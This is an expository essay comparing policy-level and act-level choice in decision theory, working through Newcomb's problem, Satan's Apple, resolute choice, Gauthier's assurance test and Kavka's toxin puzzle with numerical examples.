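# Choosing policies or choosing acts: joint optimisation across agents and branches compared with expected utility

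## Acts, policies and when the two ways of choosing agree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the result. The standard account describes her by her probabilities, which measure how likely she thinks each state of the world is, and her utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The standard advice is to pick an option with the highest expected utility.

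That advice doesn't specify whether the options are acts or policies. An act is something she can do now, while a policy is a function that assigns an act (or a probability distribution over acts) to every observation she might make. For example, she chooses an act if she hears a forecast of rain and then reaches for an umbrella, but a policy if she decides the night before to take the umbrella if rain is forecast and leave it otherwise. Choosing acts and choosing policies usually lead to the same behaviour, and a short proof shows why. Philosophers disagree about the cases where an assumption of that proof fails.

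### An umbrella and a forecast

*Sequential Decisions*, a textbook treatment of choices that follow observations, gives the example of an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella after hearing a weather forecast. Her prior probability of rain, before she hears the forecast, is 0.3. The forecast can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on dry days and 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6 on wet days. Her utility on a dry day is 100 without the umbrella and 20 with it, and on a wet day it is 0 without the umbrella and 70 with it.

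Suppose the forecast is rainy. A dry day with a rainy forecast had probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and a wet day with a rainy forecast had probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A rainy forecast therefore had probability 0.25 in all, and the probability of rain given that forecast is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. Revising a prior in this way is Bayesian updating. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.72 × 70 + 0.28 × 20 = 56, against 28 for leaving it. The same arithmetic for each forecast gives:

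| Forecast | Its probability | Probability of rain after it | Expected utility of taking | Expected utility of leaving | Probability × best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.084 | 24.2 | 91.6 | 49 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.349 | 37.4 | 65.1 | 14 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 56 | 28 | 14 |

An agent who waits for the forecast needs only one row of this table, and she will take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. An agent who chooses a policy has eight policies to compare, since there are three forecasts and two acts for each. Under the prior, always taking the umbrella is worth 35 and always leaving it is worth 70. Taking it only after a rainy forecast is worth 77, the sum of the last column, and no other policy does as well, so both agents behave alike.

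A decision tree is a branching diagram of the same problem, with a fork for the forecast, then one for the act, then one for the weather. A policy specifies one branch at every fork where the agent chooses, while an act is one branch at the fork she has reached.

### The two rules and the proof that they agree

Write w for a state of the world, o for an observation, a for an act and u(w, a) for the utility of doing a in w. The act-level rule takes the observation as given:

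choose the act a that maximises EU(a | o) = Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, a)

The policy-level rule uses the prior, and ranks policies π:

choose the policy π that maximises V(π) = Σ_w Σ_o P(w) · P(o | w) · u(w, π(o)), then perform π(o)

Now P(w) · P(o | w) is the probability that w and o occur together, and so is P(o) · P(w | o). Putting the second product in place of the first and collecting the terms for each observation gives

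V(π) = Σ_o P(o) · EU(π(o) | o)

The act that the policy assigns to a rainy forecast appears in only one term of this sum, so changing it does not affect the terms for sunny and cloudy forecasts. The agent can therefore maximise V(π) by maximising each term separately. If P(o) is positive, it scales the term without changing which act is best, so the agent should choose the act with the highest EU(a | o), as the act-level rule requires. If P(o) is zero, the term is zero whatever the agent does, so the policy-level rule permits any act.

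In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) proved the equivalence for problems in which the agent can also pay for information. They call the observation-by-observation method the extensive form of analysis and the comparison of whole strategies the normal form. In their example, an agent can install an electronic component as it is, adjust it by hand first, or run an imperfect test before deciding. Working backwards from the end of the decision tree, they value testing at 76 and adjusting without a test at 82. Comparing complete strategies, they get 82 for adjusting without a test, 81 for installing the component as it is, 76 for adjusting only after a bad test result and 57 for adjusting only after a good one. Adjusting without a test is therefore the best choice under both methods.

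Here the agent's first choice affects what she later observes, since there is no test result without a test. She can still solve the later choice for each possible first choice and then compare the first choices, provided that she remembers what she has done and seen. Raiffa and Schlaifer preferred the extensive form on practical grounds, because someone who has already seen the result need not work out what she would have done after every other result. This saves work even in small problems. A fire-alarm problem in *Sequential Decisions* with only two yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 policies.

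The proof does require five conditions, which are easy to miss in the umbrella example. The chance of an observation must not depend on what the agent would do after it. She must make each observation at most once. Her payoff after o must depend only on π(o), not on what the policy assigns to other observations. She must be free to combine any available act after one observation with any available act after another. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) states this condition explicitly for statistical decision rules. Finally, the value of a policy must be a probability-weighted sum, because otherwise there are no separate terms to maximise.

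### Prediction and correlation

The most familiar reason the two ways of choosing disagree is that other people act on what they expect the agent to do. In an example from the online forum LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, revenge would only leave her worse off, so under the act-level rule she should let it go. But whether Bob steals may depend on what he expects her to do. Suppose Alice loses L from a theft and a further c if she takes revenge, and the probability of theft is p if she is forgiving and q if she is vengeful. Vengeance is the better policy whenever q(L + c) is less than pL, even though she loses c each time she carries it out.

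A second case from the same page links the payoffs and leaves the observations unchanged. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. A simulation has determined what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. Asking for $20 on both sides of the coin is worth $20, asking for $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the policy-level rule selects $20 on both sides. An agent who considers only her present act must first estimate what she would choose on the other side. If she treats that choice as fixed and is more than two-thirds confident that it is $10, she does better by asking for $10 herself. Asking for $10 can therefore be sensible on each side given the same choice on the other, even though it earns her half of what she would get by asking for $20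 on both.

Newcomb's problem concerns how an agent should treat a fact that is correlated with her choice but not caused by it. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor guessed that she would take both.

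Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act should be judged by the outcomes to be expected on learning that it is performed. It weights each state S by its probability conditional on the act, P(S | a). Let r be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either choice, and let utility equal dollars. Then

taking one box: r × 1,000,000

taking both boxes: (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

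One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000r exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 95 per cent, the figure that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses, one-boxing has a value of 950,000 and two-boxing has a value of 51,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by the outcomes it can be expected to cause. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. So under CDT the million has the same probability, m, whichever act she is considering. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000m, and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more for every value of m, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the reasoning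 with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend has seen, she would advise taking both. Defenders of one-boxing answer that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and philosophers have disagreed about the problem for over fifty years.

The same split appears without any predictor. Suppose two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets eight. If each is 80 per cent confident that the other will choose as she does, the figures in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give an expected sentence of 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confession because it is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. One can also evaluate joint policies, which assign an act to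 each prisoner, and mutual silence is better for both than mutual confession.

Philosophers usually state CDT and EDT as rules for choosing acts, and the disagreement between them is separate from the one between acts and policies. In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing before she chooses that could have been otherwise, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. A policy-level rule still needs some account of how the prediction depends on the policy. If she adopts her policy before the predictor has studied her, adopting it can cause the prediction, and even a causal calculation favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005. If she evaluates her policy once the boxes are in front of her, a causal calculation favours taking both. The result therefore depends heavily on when she evaluates the policy, which a preference for policies over acts does not specify.

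The two ways of choosing can also disagree when no second party is involved. An agent with imperfect recall may forget earlier acts or observations and be unable to tell two occasions of choice apart. A single entry π(o) then determines what she does on both, so the sum no longer splits into one term for each choice.

### Two separate disputes

So far this section has valued policies by expected utility, but statisticians often use other criteria. One is minimax, which picks the decision rule whose worst case is least bad. Under minimax, it can matter whether an agent chooses before or after observing, even when nobody is predicting anyone. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives a small example in which an agent must guess whether a quantity is 0 or 1 and considers a whole set of probability distributions possible. Before the observation, her best minimax rule is to guess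 1 whatever she observes, for an expected loss of 1/3. After the observation, her best choice by the same criterion is to pick 0 or 1 at random with equal chances. The two differ because one distribution has to serve as the worst case for the entire rule before the observation, while afterwards each observation can have its own worst case.

The umbrella example shows the same thing. Suppose the agent ignores her prior for rain, keeps the forecast probabilities, and cares only about how she fares in the worse kind of weather. Once she has heard a forecast, both kinds of weather are still possible. Taking the umbrella guarantees at least 20, while leaving it guarantees nothing, so she always takes it if she chooses act by act. If she compares the eight policies in advance, always taking the umbrella gives 20 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. Leaving it after a sunny forecast and taking it otherwise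 gives an average of 76 on dry days and 59.5 on wet days. Its worst case, 59.5, is the best of the eight.

| | Judged by expected utility | Judged by the worse weather |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an act after the forecast | Take it only if rainy | Always take it |
| Choosing among the eight policies in advance | Take it only if rainy | Take it if cloudy or rainy |

The rows of this table concern whether an agent should apply her standard to acts or to policies, and the columns concern whether expected utility is the right standard for a policy. These two disputes are easy to confuse because departing from expected utility can make the two ways of choosing disagree, as it does here. Lim and Park describe a regulator who publishes a rule for approving new drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that meets every condition. She may have changed her mind about whether to choose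 acts or policies, or about the standard. She may also have changed her mind about neither, if the published rule was a minimax rule and she applied the same cautious standard again once she had the data.

Lim and Park also show that if a problem has a least favourable prior (the prior under which even the best rule does worst), the minimax rule maximises expected utility under that prior. It still does so after the data arrive, provided the agent updates the prior in the usual way. To that extent the rule looks Bayesian, but the least favourable prior depends on the decision problem and the rules available in it. It need not match the agent's beliefs, so she may have no reason to follow the rule after seeing the data.

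## The case for choosing each act by present expected utility

An agent can only decide what she does now. She can't change her past acts, and she will choose her later acts when she gets to them. Her present beliefs also include everything she has learned since she made her plans. A defender of the act-level rule can therefore argue that an earlier plan adds nothing. If the plan was to perform the act that now has the highest expected utility, she has reason to perform that act anyway. If the plan was to do something else, she expects to do worse by following it, even though it once looked best. This is why, under the act-level rule, Alice should not take revenge on Bob.

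In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) also consider someone who makes a series of rational choices and ends up badly off. A critic might grant that every choice was rational and still call the pattern irrational. They reply that a standard for patterns could not move anyone to act, because people face individual decisions at particular times. If she makes each of those decisions rationally, decision theory gives no grounds for criticising her.

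She still has to take the future into account. Arntzenius and colleagues think it is plainly a mistake to evaluate an offer without considering which later offers one will accept.

### Predicting one's own later choices

An agent who practises sophisticated choice predicts what she will do at each later decision and chooses now given those predictions. She works backwards from the last decision in the tree, much as Raiffa and Schlaifer do in their extensive-form analysis. But she predicts each later decision from what she will want when she makes it, which may differ from what she wants now.

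Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Some illustrative utilities turn this into a short decision tree:

| First choice | Second choice | Value to her now | Value to her once at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | None | 5 | – |
| Go to the bar | Don't drink | 8 | 4 |
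| Go to the bar | Drink | 0 | 6 |

At the bar she will prefer drinking, by 6 to 4. Going therefore leads to an outcome that she now values at 0, and she does better to stay at home for 5. The plan of going and not drinking is worth 8, but she sets it aside because she won't carry it out. If she is unsure of herself and thinks she will drink with probability p, going is worth 8(1 − p), so she should stay at home whenever p is above 3/8. (Defenders of resolute choice think that she could instead go and stick to her plan.)

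Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches the same verdict about someone who declines an invitation because she expects to procrastinate if she accepts. She may deserve criticism for past weakness of will, or for believing without good evidence that she will procrastinate. If neither criticism applies, Hedden finds nothing irrational in her, even though accepting and then doing the work would have been better.

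### Hedden's argument that rationality concerns an agent at a time

Hedden holds more broadly that the requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a moment, called a time-slice, and not to the whole person over time. He argues that what someone ought to believe or do should depend only on her present state of mind, since we can't fairly criticise her for failing to respond to something she was in no position to see.

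Hedden supports this with an argument about what an agent's options are. An option must be something she can do and something she believes to be fully under her control, and which options she has must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Crossing a swollen creek is not an option for a hiker who is able to do it but seriously doubts that she can, and it would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that only decisions meet all three conditions. An agent can decide now to carry out a sequence of acts, and that decision is one of her options, but the sequence is not.

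He applies this to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both donations, they cancel out. The young man would most like to make only the left-wing donation, then neither, then both, then only the right-wing one. The older man has the same ranking with left and right exchanged. Each does better by his own standards if he donates, whatever the other does, so he gives away the whole inheritance, although at both ages he would have preferred making neither donation to making both.

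Many philosophers infer from results of this kind that the preferences behind them must be irrational. As Hedden reconstructs their reasoning, the nobleman does something wrong whatever he does, because he either withholds a donation he ought to make or performs a sequence of acts he ought not to perform. Hedden denies that he ought not to perform the sequence, since a sequence is not an option and "ought" doesn't apply to it. Each decision has to be assessed separately. If the young nobleman believes that his decision will control his older self, he should decide to donate early and not late, and he makes a mistake if he leaves the later donation open. If he believes it won't, signing the contract is rational, and so is the later donation, given what he wants by then.

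Hedden compares the nobleman's two selves to the two prisoners who both confess. Few people conclude that such a pair, taken as a single agent, is irrational. He doesn't think this comparison excuses every set of preferences that leads to a loss. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with. Hedden thinks her preferences may well be irrational, but if they are, the reason must be that nothing could justify all three at once.

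The comparison with prisoners is persuasive in the nobleman's case because his two selves want different things, but it is less persuasive for someone whose aims never change.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which an agent whose desires never change still ends up badly off. In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the nth is worth 1/2ⁿ. She can stay in the Garden of Eden unless she accepts infinitely many pieces, in which case she must leave, and leaving is worth −10 to her.

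Consider the nth piece, and suppose that her choice about it has no bearing on her other choices. Either she accepts infinitely many of the others or she doesn't. If she does, she has to leave whether or not she takes this one, and taking it adds 1/2ⁿ. If she doesn't, she stays whether or not she takes it, and taking it again adds 1/2ⁿ. So she should accept. The same reasoning applies to every piece, and Eve ends up with

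1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

She would have had 0 if she had declined them all, and very nearly 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

Arntzenius and colleagues give different answers depending on whether Eve chooses all the pieces at once or one at a time. If she chooses all at once, they deny that she must take every piece. They compare her to someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If the green trousers go better than any others with whatever else the person wears, the best outfit includes them. This reasoning works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best selection of pieces. She can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many. They can advise her only to take some very large finite number.

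If she chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on what she believes about her later choices. If she is confident that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it, as sophisticated choice recommends. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she can treat those as fixed, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. Even if she announces at the start that she will stop after a million pieces, taking the next one would still give her slightly more apple with no further penalty, so the announcement gives her no reason to refuse it.

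To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that he can't affect what the others do. Eve is better off with piece 37 whatever they have chosen, so he recommends taking it, and all the others recommend taking theirs. If he thinks that the others reason as he does, his refusing would be evidence that they refuse too, and EDT would count that in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count it. Meacham avoids this complication by stipulating that Eve regards her choices as causally and evidentially independent, so that CDT and EDT both lead her to −9.

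The infinite number of pieces matters a great deal here. Suppose Satan cut only ten pieces, the smallest worth 1/1,024, and Eve had to leave for taking all ten. She could then reason backwards. Having taken nine, she would refuse the tenth. Knowing this, she would take the first nine, for a total of 511/512. The original case has no last piece to reason back from, so she can't use this standard method of sophisticated choice. One could conclude that Satan's Apple is a problem about infinity and tells us little about ordinary choices. Hedden says something close to this when he calls Eve's preferences perfectly rational and blames the infinite number of decisions. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats the case as more troubling, because Eve's preferences have no obvious defect and yet she can be exploited in the same way as the person with the pies.

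### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve loses because she cannot bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit at the start to taking a million pieces and no more, she would do so and stay in the Garden. Unlike Ulysses, who needed to bind himself because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, Eve needs to bind herself even though her values stay the same and she is rational throughout. Arntzenius and colleagues don't regard her inability to do so as a failure of rationality. The commitment would also have to be extremely firm, because if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

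Meacham generalises this diagnosis into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The article doesn't state the principle outright, but Meacham reports that its authors confirmed it as their view. Agents can bind themselves, in his sense, if they have extra acts available, each of which takes them straight to the outcome of some complete plan. Willpower would not be enough, because an agent who always did as she planned, but who also maximised expected utility at every step, would plan to take each piece and then take it.

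The principle would excuse more than Eve's loss. In a case that Meacham takes from Reed Richter, a man halfway between Aleppo and Damascus knows that Death has an appointment with him in whichever city Death predicted he would go to. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so according to CDT he should turn round. The same thing then happens on the way to Damascus. He spends four hours going back and forth, as he could have predicted at the outset. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there, so under the Binding Principle CDT is not to blame. The principle would also affect the argument that one-boxers must be doing something right because they end up richer.

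Meacham rejects the principle, mainly because adding binding acts to a decision problem makes it a different problem. That Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't improve the advice she gets when she can't. He compares this appeal to binding with a defence of CDT that appeals to random choice. The traveller would have an even chance of surviving if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, but we still want to know what he should do without such a coin.

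He does accept a weaker principle, that it is unfair to blame a decision rule for a bad result if no rule could avoid that result without binding. But some rules do avoid Eve's result without binding. Meacham constructs one that ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and utilities and tells her to perform the act that the best strategy assigns to her situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. Since Eve has no best strategy, he lets her settle for one that is close enough, so the rule allows her to stop after finitely many pieces.

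This shows that Eve's loss is avoidable, because nothing prevents her from refusing the next piece. It doesn't show that she has a reason to refuse, and Arntzenius and colleagues deny that she has one. Meacham claims only that her loss counts against standard decision theory and has to be weighed with everything else. He concedes that his own rule would send the alcoholic to the bar, because it evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it. In the tree above, the rule would pick the plan worth 8, and she would probably end up with 0.

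One version of Meacham's rule uses only the agent's current utilities, her available acts and her current beliefs, including her beliefs about what her initial probabilities might have been. She could follow that version and still satisfy Hedden's demand that rationality depend only on her present state of mind. So even if Hedden is right that only present decisions are open to criticism, the act-level view needs a further argument that she should rank those decisions by present expected utility.

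### Two ways to extend evidential decision theory

For someone who accepts EDT, there is also some doubt about what present expected utility is. When several acts lie ahead, she has to decide whether only the next one counts as evidence about the world or the later ones do too. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two natural answers. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows it and u(e) the utility that comes with e. Action-evidential decision theory conditions on the next act alone:

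V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Policy-evidential decision theory conditions on everything the agent would do from then on, written here as π_later:

V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, π_later) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy from that point. CDT has only one extension, because it treats acts as interventions, and intervening on a later act doesn't change the probability of earlier events. All three theories require a policy to assign the best available act at every point, so none of them recommends a plan that the agent would later abandon.

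One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before she chooses. The predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the box is equally likely to be full or empty to begin with, and the decision to look carries no information about which it is. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values, in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
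|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The theories disagree about the first two rows. An action-evidential agent who considers looking gives the box an even chance of being full, because she hasn't yet reached the choice between one box and two. A policy-evidential agent already counts that later choice as evidence. If her policy is to take one box, she is 99 per cent confident that she will see a million dollars when she looks.

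The two agents still behave alike in this example. Once either has seen what is in the box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so neither would carry out the policy in the first row. An agent that looks will therefore take both boxes, and each agent prefers to leave the box closed and take only that box. But not looking is worth $990,000 − $501,000 = $489,000 to the action-evidential agent and $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to the policy-evidential agent. Suppose someone charged $600,000 to keep the box closed, and paying carried no information about its contents. The policy-evidential agent would pay and the action-evidential agent would look, although they have the same probabilities and utilities and both accept EDT.

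## The case for keeping to an earlier plan

Under the act-level rule, the alcoholic stays at home because she can't count on her later self to follow the plan of going to the bar and not drinking. Some philosophers think a rational agent could count on this, because adopting a good plan can give her a reason to follow it, even when departing from it would come out better in a fresh calculation.

### Resolute choice

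The philosopher Edward McClennen called keeping to an earlier plan "resolute choice". A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and later acts on it because she adopted it. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen describes this as a capacity to coordinate with one's future selves, and says that the standard model of expected utility reasoning needs revising to allow for it.

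McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, traces the standard view to a condition he calls separability. This requires the alcoholic at the bar to choose between drinking and not drinking in the same way whether or not she has a plan. Without a plan she would order a drink, so she must also order one after planning not to. McClennen objects that this rules out real coordination over time and leaves her only sophisticated choice.

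She could also use outside help, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but outside help has a cost. In the earlier example, going to the bar without drinking was worth 8 to her beforehand and staying at home was worth 5. If she pays a friend 1 to stop her from ordering a drink, she gets 7 instead of the 8 that a resolute agent gets.

It is less obvious why her later self should cooperate. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan she can defend both when she makes it and when she has to act on it. Once she is at the bar, not drinking is worth 4 to her. Suppose that by then she would value having stayed at home at only 3. Sophisticated choice would have kept her at home, so keeping to the plan leaves her better off by her later standards (4 against 3) as well as her earlier ones (8 against 5). If she would by then have valued the evening at home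 at 5, this defence would fail.

McClennen also used resolute choice to defend agents whose attitudes to risk conflict with expected utility theory, but the bar example does not depend on that defence.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Keeping to a plan matters more when other people can foresee whether the agent will keep to it. In Derek Parfit's example, a stranded traveller asks a passing driver to take him out of the desert. He has no money with him and can only promise to pay when they reach town. The driver is a good judge of character and will take him only if she foresees that he will pay. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, death is worth $0 and the driver wants $1,000.

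Once he is in town, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. If he doesn't care about the driver or his reputation, the act-level rule tells him to keep the money. CDT and EDT agree about this, because he already knows that he is safe. But a driver who foresees it will leave him in the desert. If she predicts correctly with probability r, the two kinds of traveller can expect:

one who will pay: r × 999,000

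one who won't pay: (1 − r) × 1,000,000

The traveller who will pay does better than the one who won't whenever the accuracy r is above about 0.5003. At 95 per cent accuracy, the first can expect 949,050 and the second 50,000.

These figures show which kind of traveller it is better to be, but not that he should pay once he has reached town. McClennen's argument does apply to that choice, because even by his standards in town, the traveller is far better off paying than he would have been if the driver had left him behind.

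### Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance

David Gauthier first defended a similar view, which he called constrained maximisation, in his book *Morals by Agreement*. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes the thesis as the claim that it is rational, under certain conditions, to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and otherwise maximises her own utility. She gains because people who recognise her disposition are willing to deal with her.

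Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a more detailed account, which starts with an example of two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen a week before her neighbour's, and she wants his help harvesting them. She is about to retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by helping him in return. On payoffs Gauthier uses later in the article, harvesting alone is worth 5 to her, mutual help is worth 8, and taking his help without returning it is worth 10. The neighbour will help only if she sincerely assures him that she will return the favour, and she is a poor liar.

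She would do best to give the assurance and then break it, but she can't choose to do both, since giving it sincerely means intending to keep it. The best course she can choose is to give it and keep it. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well someone's life goes. That includes the effects of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as those it recommends. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would now have better consequences.

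He doesn't think people should keep every assurance. Someone who thoughtlessly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise if the friend will hardly mind. But excusing her from every assurance she shouldn't have given would be too lenient. Suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If she treated overpaying as a reason not to pay at all, nobody who knew this would sell to her.

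Gauthier's test therefore compares two quantities when the time to act comes:

K = how well her life will go if she does the best act compatible with her commitment

N = how well it would have gone if she had never committed herself

If keeping the commitment is worth at least as much to her (K) as never having made it (N), she should keep it. If K is smaller, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. N is only a benchmark, since she can no longer choose to have made no commitment. The farmer should return her neighbour's help because keeping her commitment gives her 8 and making none would have given her 5, even though she could get 10 by refusing. An agent who never gave an assurance has nothing to keep, however much she would have gained by giving one, so the test doesn't require her to follow a plan that she would have made but didn't.

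### Threats that have failed

In Gauthier's next example, two neighbours maintain a lane together. One proposes to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. Suppose that sharing the work is worth 3 to her, doing it alone 2 and losing the lane 0. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat gives her 0 (K), while she would have had 2 (N) if she had never made it. Because K is smaller than N, she should maintain the lane alone. She can foresee this, so if she is rational she can't sincerely make the threat.

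An assurance that works benefits the agent before she has to keep it. She has to carry out a threat only if it fails, and by then it has brought her no benefit to offset the loss from carrying it out. The test therefore usually supports keeping assurances but not carrying out threats.

Gauthier had previously defended carrying out some threats, including deterrent threats. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reports that he started from the claim that forming the intention to retaliate can maximise expected utility, and so can be rational. Gauthier then held that retaliating was rational too. By 1994 he thought this view ignored the fact that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it has left her worse off.

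Gauthier's test can also prevent an agent from following the plan with the highest expected utility in advance. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that helping her neighbour will turn out so badly for the farmer that mutual help is worth 0 to her. An unconditional assurance is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 in advance, which is more than 5. But if she is unlucky, K is 0 and N is 5, so by the test she should break it. She could sincerely promise to help on condition that she is lucky, but her neighbour would get only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 by helping her on those terms, and he gets 9 if he doesn't help. She therefore ends up harvesting alone.

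He recovers part of this loss by letting her commit to a general policy. Suppose her policy is to give such assurances, and she exchanges help ten times. Eight exchanges go well and two go badly. Her total is 64, compared with 50 for always harvesting alone, so she should keep even the two unlucky assurances. A firm can defend a policy of retaliating against price-cutting in the same way, even if one act of retaliation loses money.

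Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, even when making them has positive expected value. Suppose a threat has a 0.999 chance of success. The agent gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 5,000 if it fails and she carries it out, so its expected value is 9.99 − 5 = 4.99. If it does fail, the benefits from her other threats are unlikely to make up for the loss of 5,000, and she would have done better with no policy at all. She therefore can't rationally carry out the threat or sincerely make it.

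### The toxin puzzle

In the hitchhiker case, the driver wants the payment itself. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which nobody cares whether the agent performs the act. A billionaire offers her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and any money will reach her account hours before it is time to drink. She is free to change her mind after that. If she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, her payoffs are:

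| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink at midnight | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | −10,000 | 0 |

She would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But she knows at midnight that drinking will gain her nothing and cost her $10,000, whether or not she has the money. She also can't plan to form the intention and then drop it, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. Kavka also forbids her to hire a hypnotist or to give herself a separate incentive, such as a contract that would give her money away if she didn't drink.

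Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention rests on reasons for the intended act, much as a belief rests on evidence. In his toxin puzzle, an agent is offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin. This gives her a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it, so she may be unable to form the intention.

Gauthier thinks that she should form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. Drinking as she intended leaves her with 990,000, and she would have had nothing without the intention, so by the assurance test she should drink. He points out that she would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timed device ready to pour the toxin into her mouth, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the unpleasant night. Someone who agrees with Kavka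 can accept that this shows the value of a firm decision and still deny that she has a reason to drink, since the device would work whether or not she had one.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

The toxin puzzle shows the difference between choosing a plan, forming an intention and having a disposition, which are easily confused. Choosing a plan means comparing possible courses of action and settling on one, and the agent can see that intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is the best course open to her. Forming an intention means becoming committed to drinking, which she may be unable to do if she expects to see no reason to drink tomorrow. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, and it need not depend on reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone with a superstitious fear of being jinxed if she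 takes the money and doesn't drink. She can easily intend to drink because she is confident that her fear will make her do it.

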